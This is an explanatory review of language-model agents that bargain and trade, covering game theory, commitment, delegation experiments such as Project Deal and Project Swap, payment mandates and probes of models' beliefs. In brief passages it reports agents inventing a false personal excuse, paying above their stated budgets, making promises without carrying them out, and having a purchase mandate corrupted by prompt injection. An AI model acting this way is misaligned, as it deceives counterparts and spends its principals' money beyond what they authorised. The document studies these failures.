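# Strategic reasoning, commitment and belief tracking in economic agents built on language models

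## Economic agents and two explanations of their failures

An economic agent is a language model (a computer system that reads and produces text) with instructions, tools and a memory. It bargains, trades or manages resources to reach a goal. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the other party to a negotiation or contract is its counterpart. These agents now haggle over prices, enter contracts and run businesses, some simulated and some real. They also lose money. An agent may overpay a seller who is plainly in a hurry, or promise a delivery and never make it.

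One explanation for an agent's failure is that the underlying model calculates or plans badly, or loses track of a long text, and would fail the same way in a task that involved no one else. Another is that the agent faces a problem that economists and agent theorists described decades before language models existed, such as dealing with someone whose intentions it cannot see. The distinction matters because a stronger model may fix arithmetic errors without solving the problem of a promise that neither side has any reason to keep.

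### A negotiation over one price

Suppose one agent wants to buy a used machine and another wants to sell it. The buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller will take no less than 70. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each will accept. A reservation value usually comes from an outside option, which is what a party can get if the talks fail. The buyer may know of an equivalent machine at 100, and the seller may have a standing offer of 70 from a dealer. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note, defines the reservation point as the point where the best alternative to a deal becomes preferable to further negotiation.

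The gap of 30 between the two values is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. At 82, the buyer gains 18 and the seller 12; at 95, the buyer gains 5 and the seller 25. If the dealer had offered the seller 110, the gap would be negative and the right outcome would be no deal, so an agent that always closes a deal is not necessarily a good negotiator.

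Every price between 70 and 100 is better for both sides than walking away, which makes the outcome hard to predict. The economist Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that if both parties know the limits of the range, then at any price inside it, at least one party would have accepted a worse price rather than walk away, and the other party knows it. The logic of the situation doesn't determine a price of 82 rather than any other in the range. Each side is guided by what it expects the other to accept, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it.

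Usually the parties do not even know the limits. A party's hidden characteristics, such as its reservation value, its urgency or its bargaining stance, make up its type. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, used types to avoid an infinite regress. The buyer's offer depends on what it thinks the seller's costs are, but also on what it thinks the seller thinks about the buyer's budget, and so on. Harsanyi modeled the situation as if a lottery had drawn every party's type before play began. All parties know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own type. One probability distribution then replaces the endless sequence of guesses about guesses. This model makes the strong assumption that the parties agree on the odds, and Harsanyi also extended the theory to cases where they do not.

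### Updating a belief

A belief, in this tradition, is a probability distribution over something hidden. Let the seller of the machine be either urgent or patient, and let the buyer start with a probability of 0.5 on each. The buyer knows that after a refusal an urgent seller cuts its price with probability 0.8 and a patient one with probability 0.3. The buyer refuses the opening price, and the seller cuts it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, weights each type by how strongly it predicted what happened:

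P(urgent, given one cut) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

A second refusal and a second cut raise the probability of "urgent" to 0.88, assuming each type of seller is as likely to cut the second time as the first. If the seller had held firm after the first refusal, the probability would have dropped to 0.22.

The buyer profits from this only if it bargains differently as a result. At first, a refusal had a 0.55 chance of bringing a price cut. After two cuts, another refusal has about a 0.74 chance of bringing a third, so it is a better bet than the first refusal was, unless delay is costly or the seller might leave. An agent that correctly reports 0.88 but pays the asking price anyway, when waiting carries no cost or risk, has a belief-action gap, meaning that it loses value because it does not act well on a good belief.

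Even agents that update their beliefs perfectly would not complete every beneficial trade. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that if the possible valuations are spread continuously over overlapping ranges, no bargaining procedure can secure every beneficial trade unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone takes part at an expected loss. A buyer who values the object highly gains by understating that value, and a seller gains by overstating theirs. The payments needed to make honesty worthwhile for both would exceed the gains from trade.

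Suppose each side's value for the machine is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The procedure with the highest expected gains then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Chatterjee and Samuelson had earlier analysed a game that achieves these gains, in which both sides name a price at the same moment and split the difference if the bid is above the ask. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, a seller at 70 asks for 71.67 and a buyer at 100 bids 75, so they trade at 73.33. A buyer at 90 would bid only 68.33, so there would be no sale and a surplus of 20 would be lost, though neither party had made a mistake. Across all pairs of values, about 44% of the beneficial trades fail in this way, but these are the less valuable ones and account for about 16% of the available surplus. A breakdown between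 two agents is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that either of them reasoned badly.

### Three meanings of commitment

In writing about agents, "commitment" can mean persisting with one's own plans, owing an obligation to someone else, or visibly restricting one's own options.

Interest in persistence arose because deliberation takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, observed that the world changes while an agent deliberates, so an agent that reweighed all its options at every moment would be working from outdated assumptions. They sketched a belief-desire-intention architecture, which separately represents what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Once the agent has adopted a plan, a filter discards new options that conflict with it, but an override mechanism lets some of them through for reconsideration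 if they meet conditions set by the designer. A buying agent that planned to spend 80 on the machine and 20 on transport would ignore an advertisement for a fancier model at 95, but might reconsider if that model were going for 40. The designer has to make the override sensitive enough that the agent doesn't follow a plan after the reasons for it have gone, but not so sensitive that every surprise reopens the plan and it saves no effort.

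Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made this precise by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. In the slightly altered version in *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), an agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and continues to want this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. Let p be "the factory has the machine by Friday" and q be "the factory needs it". The agent may stop when it learns that the machine has arrived, that someone else has bought the last one, or that the factory has closed, but not because it forgot the goal halfway through a long conversation.

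Forgetting was less of a worry for older agents, because programmers wrote their beliefs, goals and plans as explicit entries. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast them with language-model agents, whose knowledge is implicit in the weights of a neural network. A language model can use a new fact in its prompt, but the fact does not change the weights. The agent therefore retains what it has learned about a seller, or decided to do about it, only while the text recording it stays in the conversation or in external memory. Bădică and colleagues also warn that builders who neglect the older literature may repeat work on problems it has already addressed.

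When two agents depend on each other, it is not enough for each to persist in its own plans. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, one leading the other home. If each intends only to do its part, the leader may realise that it does not know the way, drop the goal as hopeless and speed off, leaving the other puzzled. They propose that a team member who privately discovers that the shared goal is finished or impossible should adopt a new goal of making this known to the other. This closely resembles a duty, but it is still built from the drivers' own beliefs and goals.

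Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, argued that no such construction was adequate. Singh's social commitment is a relation C(x, y, G, p), in which a debtor x owes a creditor y the condition p, within a group G whose norms provide the means of settling disputes. A later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of an eBay seller who owes a buyer a shipment of goods and may be penalised by eBay for not sending it. The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing p about. The debtor can cancel it only as the group's rules allow, but the creditor or the group can release the debtor from it. Whether the debtor has kept the commitment depends on what happens in the world, whatever the debtor has in mind. A selling agent that loses the delivery from its notes no longer plans to make it, but still owes it to the buyer.

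For Schelling, to commit oneself is to give up some freedom of choice, irreversibly and visibly, in order to gain from how others respond. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying more is then worse for the buyer than losing the house, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or give up the sale. A buyer of the machine could commit in the same way by agreeing to forfeit 30 for paying anything above 72, since at 73 a gain of 27 would become a loss of 3. A spending limit that the buyer's agent cannot change would also work, and Schelling describes such an agent, whose board of directors cannot meet again for months.

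The tactic works only if the seller can see the restriction and has not already bound itself to a price such as 90. If it has, neither side can concede and the whole surplus of 30 is lost. The seller may also pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. An agent that only announces a limit in the chat can still abandon it.

### Cheap talk and delegation

Such an announcement is cheap talk, a message that is free to send and binds no one. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, so when one of the two drivers signals that it now knows the way, the other has good reason to believe it. There is less reason to believe a seller who mentions a rival buyer at 95, because the seller benefits from being believed whether or not the rival exists. Most of what a language model says in a negotiation is cheap talk, unless a contract or an action through a tool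 backs it.

The principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, has incentives of its own, and does things that the other cannot fully observe. Schelling's essay contains several examples. An employer wants skill and effort from a salesman but pays a commission on sales because it can count them. Negotiators' pay may depend more on reaching an agreement than on how good the agreement is. If the buyer's negotiator receives 5 for any deal, it has no incentive of its own to resist a price of 99. A language model earns no commission, but instructions that stress closing a deal, or training that rewarded agreeable replies, could also make it favor reaching a deal over getting a good one.

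A principal sometimes hires an agent precisely because the agent has different incentives. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the motorist it represents because, unlike the motorist, it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. The principal needs an agent whose incentives lead to the outcome the principal wants, even if those incentives differ from the principal's own.

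### How evidence can separate the explanations

Suppose now that the buyer's agent paid 95 for the machine after the seller had cut its price twice. One possible cause is a general reasoning limit, which is a weakness in calculation, inference, planning or the use of long text that would also appear in tasks without other parties. If that is the cause, more capable models should overpay less. An experimenter could test for the weakness by replacing the two kinds of seller with two urns of coloured balls, keeping the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. An agent that still gives each urn a probability of 0.5 after two draws that favour one of them has a problem with inference that doesn't depend on dealing with a seller.

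A classical agent problem is one that economics or agent theory identified before language models existed. If a failure is of this kind, changing the situation should reduce it even if the model stays the same. The overpayment should shrink if the agent learns how urgently the seller wants to sell, or if its instructions reward a low price instead of a closed deal. The agent should break fewer promises when breaking them carries a penalty.

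Neither prediction can be tested cleanly. Telling the agent that the seller is urgent removes real uncertainty, but it also spares the agent a calculation, and an improvement could come from either. Supplying only the probability that a perfect reasoner would have derived from the same conversation, 0.88, helps separate the two effects by showing how much of the loss it recovers. Comparisons between models are also ambiguous, because a newer model is usually more capable and has also had different training in how to treat other people. These two differences do not always change together. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' promises and found far fewer failures in a frontier model than in smaller ones, yet every model made some promises without the tool call that would have carried them out.

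An agent that drifts away from its plan is a borderline case, because agent theory described this problem long ago, but it also comes from limited reasoning. Bratman and colleagues allow that an idealised agent with unlimited computing power might work out its best course afresh at every instant, and so would have little need for stable plans. Since failures of this sort fit either explanation, it is more useful to ask which repair works.

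### Why a perfect reasoner may break a promise

Some failures would remain however well the agents reasoned. Suppose the two parties agree on a price of 85, which gives each a gain of 15. They will send the money and the machine by post at the same time. No court or marketplace will enforce the deal, they will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what happened. Each can keep the agreement or defect, which means breaking it for private gain. The table shows what each party gains or loses compared with no deal.

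| | Seller ships the machine | Seller keeps the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays 85** | buyer 15, seller 15 | buyer −85, seller 85 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | buyer 100, seller −70 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

Not paying gains the buyer 85 whether the seller ships (100 against 15) or not (0 against −85), and keeping the machine gains the seller 70 whatever the buyer does. Two perfect reasoners who care only about these payoffs will both defect and end up with nothing, though both would prefer the 15 they had agreed on. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Promising more earnestly does not help, because a promise in this setting is cheap talk, meaning that nothing binds the player to keep it.

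The argument depends on the parties' preferences as well as their reasoning ability. An agent that gives enough weight to keeping its word has different payoffs and may pay. Whether defection counts as a failure also depends on whose interests are considered. A buyer that defects against an honest seller saves its principal money, at least in that transaction, but breaks its contract with the seller.

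Schelling's essay contains a game of the same form and concludes that if both parties must move at once, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. Schelling therefore counts the "right to be sued" among a corporation's useful privileges, because without it nobody could safely lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it. In the machine sale, a penalty above 85 for the buyer and above 70 for the seller makes keeping the agreement the better choice for each, whatever the other does. If no penalty is available, the parties can split the exchange into small instalments, so that each risks only one instalment at a time and stands to lose the later ones by cheating.

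Greater capability may even worsen the unprotected exchange, since a model that works out the payoffs more accurately is also more likely to identify the gain from defecting. A rise in broken promises among stronger models would then not indicate weaker reasoning. Both explanations can also apply to the same transaction. Suppose the marketplace adds a penalty of 90 for non-payment, stated deep in a long contract. A perfect reasoner that would have defected without the penalty now pays. An agent that misses the clause still does not pay, but its failure is now a reading error.

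## Representing a person's wishes in a market

In the machine sale, the buyer knew it would pay at most 100. An agent has to learn that figure from its principal, along with anything else the principal cares about, such as the machine's condition or the delivery date. Principals rarely spell all this out, because the point of delegating is to save effort. In a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as trading off the quality of decisions against the effort saved.

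People have delegated buying and selling to software before. In the 1990s, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory ran a six-hour marketplace, based on a system called Kasbah, in which about 200 people traded through software agents. With a language model, a person can give instructions just by talking.

### From an interview to instructions

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, the instructions a model reads before it starts work. One participant wanted coworkers to think of them as nice and not a haggler. Another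 told the agent to open with very low offers. A third asked it to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, which it did throughout.

The agents traded in a Slack channel. Software gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language with no set protocol, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal before it closed. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the actual goods. Participants rated the deals close to the midpoint of a seven-point fairness scale, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

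The interviews left gaps in what the agents knew about their principals. One agent judged its principal's taste very well but did not know that the principal already owned the exact snowboard it bought. Another agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up the excuse that it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet.

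### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, and the 186 deals came from one of them. In two copies, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the copies differed. Because the assignment was random and every copy had the same people and goods, Anthropic could estimate the model's effect. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

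| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so two or three dollars is a large share of the price. Two additional deals is also a lot, because the average participant in the real market made between five and six. In one pair of runs, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

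The price data cover only deals that closed. If Opus agents were also better at finding promising partners, the estimates combine that skill with skill at haggling, which Anthropic acknowledges could overstate the effect on price. Prices also show only who got more of the surplus, not whether a market of stronger agents creates more of it.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests this is because participants could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. For example, the seller who received $38 for a broken bike could not know that it might have sold for $65.

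Anthropic calls the inequality imperceptible, which is a little stronger than the survey supports. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. In a group that small, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The satisfaction estimate is also imprecise, and is consistent with a real advantage of up to about 0.7 points. The 11 who preferred Haiku's results were not necessarily mistaken, since someone may reasonably prefer a book they wanted at a poor price to a lamp they didn't want at a good one.

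Instructions about bargaining style made little measurable difference. Claude used the interviews to identify participants who had asked for aggressive tactics. When their goods sold, they sold for about $6 more, but these participants had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to roughly $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more than other buyers, also within the range of chance.

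Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than prompting. The comparison is uneven because participants received their models by lottery but chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ from others in what they own and want. Asking prices are instructions too, and higher ones may have helped. Anthropic notes a tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

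### What a short chat leaves out

Project Deal had no independent record of what each person wanted, so it could not measure how well the agents had understood them. Anthropic's more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), added such a record. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's.

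The two rankings of the ten books agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. An agent choosing between two of the books would still pick the one its principal liked less about four times in ten.

The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they did not know about the participants. For example, suppose a reader likes history best, then thrillers, then romances, but the reader's agent has the order backwards. If the reader brings a thriller and the agent swaps it for a romance, the trade is a gain by the agent's list but leaves the reader worse off. A more skilful negotiator with the same list would be more likely to make this bad trade.

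This failure looks more like a classical agent problem than a general reasoning limit, since calculation cannot recover a preference that the person never mentioned. But a better model might ask more revealing questions in the five minutes, or infer more from the answers, and the 61% reflects both what people left out and what the agent failed to pick up. Giving several models the same transcripts and comparing their rankings would help separate the two.

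Language itself probably isn't what limits accuracy. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of products and books, along with each user's past reviews. The model predicted the users' choices about as well as collaborative filtering (the standard method, which recommends what similar users chose) trained on around a million recorded interactions. Reviews of past purchases probably contain more information than a quick chat about taste, and the study measured accuracy differently, so we can't tell from its results how far a longer interview would raise the 61%.

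Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the experimenters set the instructions themselves and could hold the people and books constant, though it covers only the instructions they tried. It is also compatible with the finding about missing information, because a stronger model can win better trades, judged by what it knows, even though the largest losses come from information that none of the models had.

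In both markets, the participants worked for the company that made the agents, and in Project Deal they had volunteered. They were trading with colleagues for gift-card money or a free book, so they had little reason to lie or bargain hard. Every agent was a Claude model, and agents from one developer may share habits that make agreement easier, such as offering to split the difference. The experiments show that delegation can work under these conditions, but they give little idea of how well a Claude agent would represent a tenant against a landlord's agent that another company had built to maximise rent.

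### Limits that agents know and break

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a more commercial setting, in which one agent played the buyer of a real consumer product and another the seller, both with authority to make the deal. Some buying agents agreed to pay more than their budget, even though they had been told what it was. Some agents also accepted deals that were unreasonable for the side they represented.

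Either poor reasoning or the model's training may lead an agent to represent its principal badly. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), general-purpose frontier models that sell to several buyers concede too readily and do not find out who would pay more. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly and so rewards politeness and cooperation. Such an agent can get a bad deal for its principal without breaking any limit. If it must get at least 70 and sells at 72 when another buyer would have paid 95, it has obeyed its instructions, but its principal receives 23 less than the other buyer would have paid.

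It is unclear whether newer models still break explicit limits, and no one seems to have rerun the 2025 experiment to find out. *TERMS-Bench* (May 2026), a negotiation test, counts any offer or acceptance worse than the agent's reservation value as a critical violation, separate from lesser faults such as taking back a concession. This category suggests the error was still thought worth counting, but it does not show how often current models make it.

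Principals need not wait for the answer, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare an offer with a budget and block it.

### Mandates enforced by machine

Payment companies and technology firms are building such checks into online shopping systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) lists separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market for product data in which this type of authorisation would tie each purchase an agent makes to its owner's budget and constraints.

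A signed purchase can still be a bad one, because the signature proves only who authorised it. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* cites adversarial tests by Debi and colleagues that used prompt injection, which is text planted for a model to read and mistake for instructions. The attack distorted the agent's reasoning while it was drawing up the mandate, and the protocol then carried out the corrupted mandate correctly. A bad purchase can also go through without an attacker. A signed limit of $100 would have allowed the second snowboard if it cost no more than that.

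Mandates can also fail by blocking trades that both principals would welcome. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each give their agent a rule that it cannot break and that they cannot cheaply override later, much like Schelling's agent whose board will not meet for months. The seller's rule promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, as the seller's agent estimates it. The buyer's rule demands at least a share σ of the value, as the buyer's agent estimates it. With estimates S and B, the seller's agent asks for (1 − η)S and the buyer's agent pays at most (1 − σ)B, so they trade only if

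(1 − η)S ≤ (1 − σ)B.

If both principals choose the same share, the condition reduces to S ≤ B. The agents will therefore fail to trade whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate, even though they have the same idea of fairness. Myerson and Satterthwaite's lost trades came from each side's incentive to misstate its valuation, but here a trade can fail even when both agents are honest.

Suppose a product is worth either 60 or 120 to the buyer, with equal odds, and both principals set a share of 20%. The seller's agent has a signal about the value that is right 90% of the time, and the buyer's agent has one that is right 60% of the time. Both signals indicate 120. The seller's agent estimates the value at 114 and asks for 91.20. The buyer's agent, going by its own signal, estimates 96 and will pay no more than 76.80, so there is no sale even though both signals indicated the higher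 value.

This trade can still happen if the seller's agent proves what its signal was. The buyer's agent can then combine the two signals by Bayes' rule, which raises its estimate to about 115.90 and its ceiling to about 92.70, and the sale goes ahead at 91.20. If the buyer's own signal had pointed to 60, the same proof would have raised its ceiling only to about 89.10, and the agents would still not trade. Proof does not directly help if the buyer simply demands a larger share than the seller offers, because that is a conflict over terms.

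Xie distinguishes proof of a signal from proof of execution. Proof of a high signal can justify a high price, while proof of execution shows that the seller's agent set the price by its declared rule instead of charging whatever it thought the buyer would pay. Neither proof shows what the product is worth, or whether the rule matches wishes that the principal never expressed.

These proofs affect how much freedom principals give their agents. In Xie's model, a principal writes a rigid mandate when it cannot see how the other side behaves, and can leave its agent more discretion when it can check. Sellers may still supply too little proof, because they bear its cost while buyers share the benefit by having less to inspect. They may also supply too much if proof mainly helps them charge more. If the parties expect to meet again, the seller has a further reason for restraint, because an offer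 above the buyer's ceiling damages the relationship even if the buyer's agent refuses it, provided the buyer can tell who made it.

These results are all theoretical and assume that agents form correct Bayesian estimates and that principals choose their mandates strategically. Evidence from Project Swap suggests that a principal's rule may be based on a poor picture of what the principal wants.

### A neutral model that hears both sides

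A buyer with an urgent deadline has a reason to hide it while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. If the seller also wants to close quickly and hides it for the same reason, neither learns that a fast sale suits them both. In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a solution called post-settlement settlement. After the parties reach a deal, a neutral outsider hears each side in confidence and suggests a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept. Since either side can insist on the original price, revealing the deadline is much less risky than it was before the deal.

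Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, used a language model, GPT-4.1, as the outside party in a negotiation. They paired 344 people online to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer played a small business owner. In the treatment group, the model interviewed each party privately after they had reached a deal. It could read their deal and their conversation but not their confidential instructions. A second instance of the model then used the two interviews to draft a new agreement.

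Both parties accepted the new draft in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The drafts kept the price the same in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. They added non-price terms such as payment dates, who would handle the transfer of the domain and who would pay the fees. Only 16% of these pairs had included any non-price terms in their own agreements, and many of those terms just restated the price or the ownership. People in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a control group that kept its original deals.

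Earlier software had much less success with Raiffa's idea. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 system by Rangaswamy and Shell. Of the 14 pairs that reached its final stage with an inefficient deal, only three improved on it. The system based its suggestions on preferences people had entered before negotiating, and some reported that their preferences had since changed. It also required the pairs to reopen talks. With the language model, the parties gave their preferences in a short interview after the deal, then only had to accept or reject the new terms the model wrote.

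The size of the benefit is uncertain. Yang and Nyarko point out that the control group had no interview, so some of the added satisfaction may come from the attention, or from hearing an offer described as good for everyone. Satisfaction and acceptance also don't measure payoffs, and nobody carried out the terms to see whether they were worth having. Participants were told that they were not competing with each other for the bonus, which would have made it easier to be candid than in most sales.

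The negotiators were people, so they could answer new questions about what they wanted. If two agents had made the original deal, the neutral model would have to interview their principals, because an agent that knows its principal only from a five-minute chat has little more to reveal.

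## Forming and updating beliefs about other players

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants must still work out who it is dealing with. In the machine sale, the buyer learned about the seller by watching it cut its price, then had to decide whether to refuse again. It could have misjudged the seller or chosen badly given what it had learned. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to separate these two kinds of error by examining the internal activity of language models as they played games.

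The models tested were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (70B means 70 billion parameters). All three are open-weight, so anyone can download and inspect them. They date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best current models.

### Three games with hidden information

The first game is a repeated matrix game in which the model and an opponent simultaneously choose action A or B in each of up to 30 rounds. The model sees the payoffs and every past move. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate. In a variant with no past moves, the model has to use the payoffs to calculate the game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

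The second game is an enlarged version of Kuhn Poker. Three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The player with the highest card among those who have not folded wins. The hidden variable is an opponent's card, and the betting is the main evidence about it.

In the third game, The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which one is secret, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue. The chameleon has to infer the secret word from the clues, and the others have to infer who the chameleon is before all four vote on it. If the secret is "industrial revolution", a clue such as "steam" shows the others that the speaker knows the word, but it also helps the chameleon guess it.

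### Stated and decoded beliefs

The obvious way to learn what a model believes is to ask it. Sobotka and colleagues did this by showing each model the game so far and asking, for example, which card a certain player was most likely to hold.

Sobotka and colleagues also looked for the same information inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action, and fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights that best predicted the true answer in one set of games and measured the probe's accuracy in others. They did not change the model or, in these tests, give it the probe's output.

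The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five targets: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. They also beat a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. For the secret word, the stated beliefs were more accurate.

Sobotka and colleagues attribute this exception to their method. Secret words, unlike cards, have no natural order, and predicting them directly would have required a more complicated probe. Instead of training one, they measured how closely the activations matched the model's numerical representation of each candidate word.

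The exception is also a reason for caution about the other four results. A trained probe learns from many games labeled with the right answers, whereas the model answers the question without such practice. If a model habitually overestimates its opponents' cards, the probe can learn to correct for this, but the model's stated answer will still contain the error. Decoding did worse than the stated answer only for the secret word, which was also the only target where the decoding method lacked this advantage.

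### Inference in several steps

In another set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to work out which. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A multiplies the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51. If the types are equally likely at first, five A's and three B's bring the odds to nearly 8 to 1 in favor of the second type.

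Sobotka and colleagues made the task harder by adding steps to the inference.

| Steps | How the two types differ | What the model has to work out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often they play A | The opponent's frequency of A | Above 75% for the larger models |
| 2 | How often they play A in "blue" rounds and in "red" rounds | A separate frequency for each color | Below 65% |
| 3 | Their payoffs | The equilibrium for each set of payoffs, then which one the opponent's play resembles | No better than for two steps, and sometimes near the 50% of guessing |

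The models could estimate an opponent's strategy and, to some extent, an equilibrium when each was a separate task, but they did much worse when they had to combine the two. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks differ in more than the number of steps, so the number of steps may not explain the whole decline. The simplicity of the probe does not seem to explain it, because a more flexible, nonlinear probe showed a similar decline.

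### Early evidence, late evidence and drift

When an opponent plays A with a fixed probability, the order of its moves carries no information, so an A in the first round should count as much as an A in the eighth. In Llama's activations at round 15, however, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, and those in the middle were the hardest. Human memory shows a similar pattern, with a primacy effect for early items and a recency effect for late ones.

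Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end of a negotiation and cheating in the middle, but they did not test such an attack. They measured how easily a probe can recover each move, which may differ from how much the move influences the model's decision.

A more direct test compares each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure for this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* It uses the logarithm of the odds, which turns Bayes' rule into addition. With the two types above, observing A should raise the log odds of the second type by ln(0.63/0.28) ≈ 0.81, and observing B should lower them by about 0.67, however many rounds have passed. The coefficient is the correlation between these required changes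 and the model's actual ones. Imran and colleagues found that larger and more capable models tended to score higher.

A model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect correlation, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope of the relationship, which is 1 when the updates are the right size. With a slope of 0.5, an A would move a model from even odds to 60% for the second type, instead of the correct 69%.

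In the early rounds, Llama's decoded beliefs moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. The coefficient then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. The slope also fell, so the model reacted less and less to new evidence. Stated beliefs were less coherent than decoded ones at the start, and their coherence also declined.

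One possible explanation is that the models track the share of A's so far, but the study does not test this. Each new round changes that share less than the previous round did, whereas the Bayesian log odds keep changing by the same amount. In a negotiation, an agent like this would update its beliefs a lot after a seller's first concession and hardly at all after the tenth.

### From belief to action

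In the second half of the study, Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models act well on what they have inferred. For each matrix game, they calculated the best action against the opponent's strategy as given by the model's decoded belief. This action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, switching to it would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available from knowing the opponent's true strategy. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between choosing at random and playing optimally.

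The 95% figure measures how often there was a gain, however small, so even a model that picked the better action with probability 0.99 would fall short of a rule that always picked it. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison using only each model's most likely action, but the 34.4% better shows how much the models were losing.

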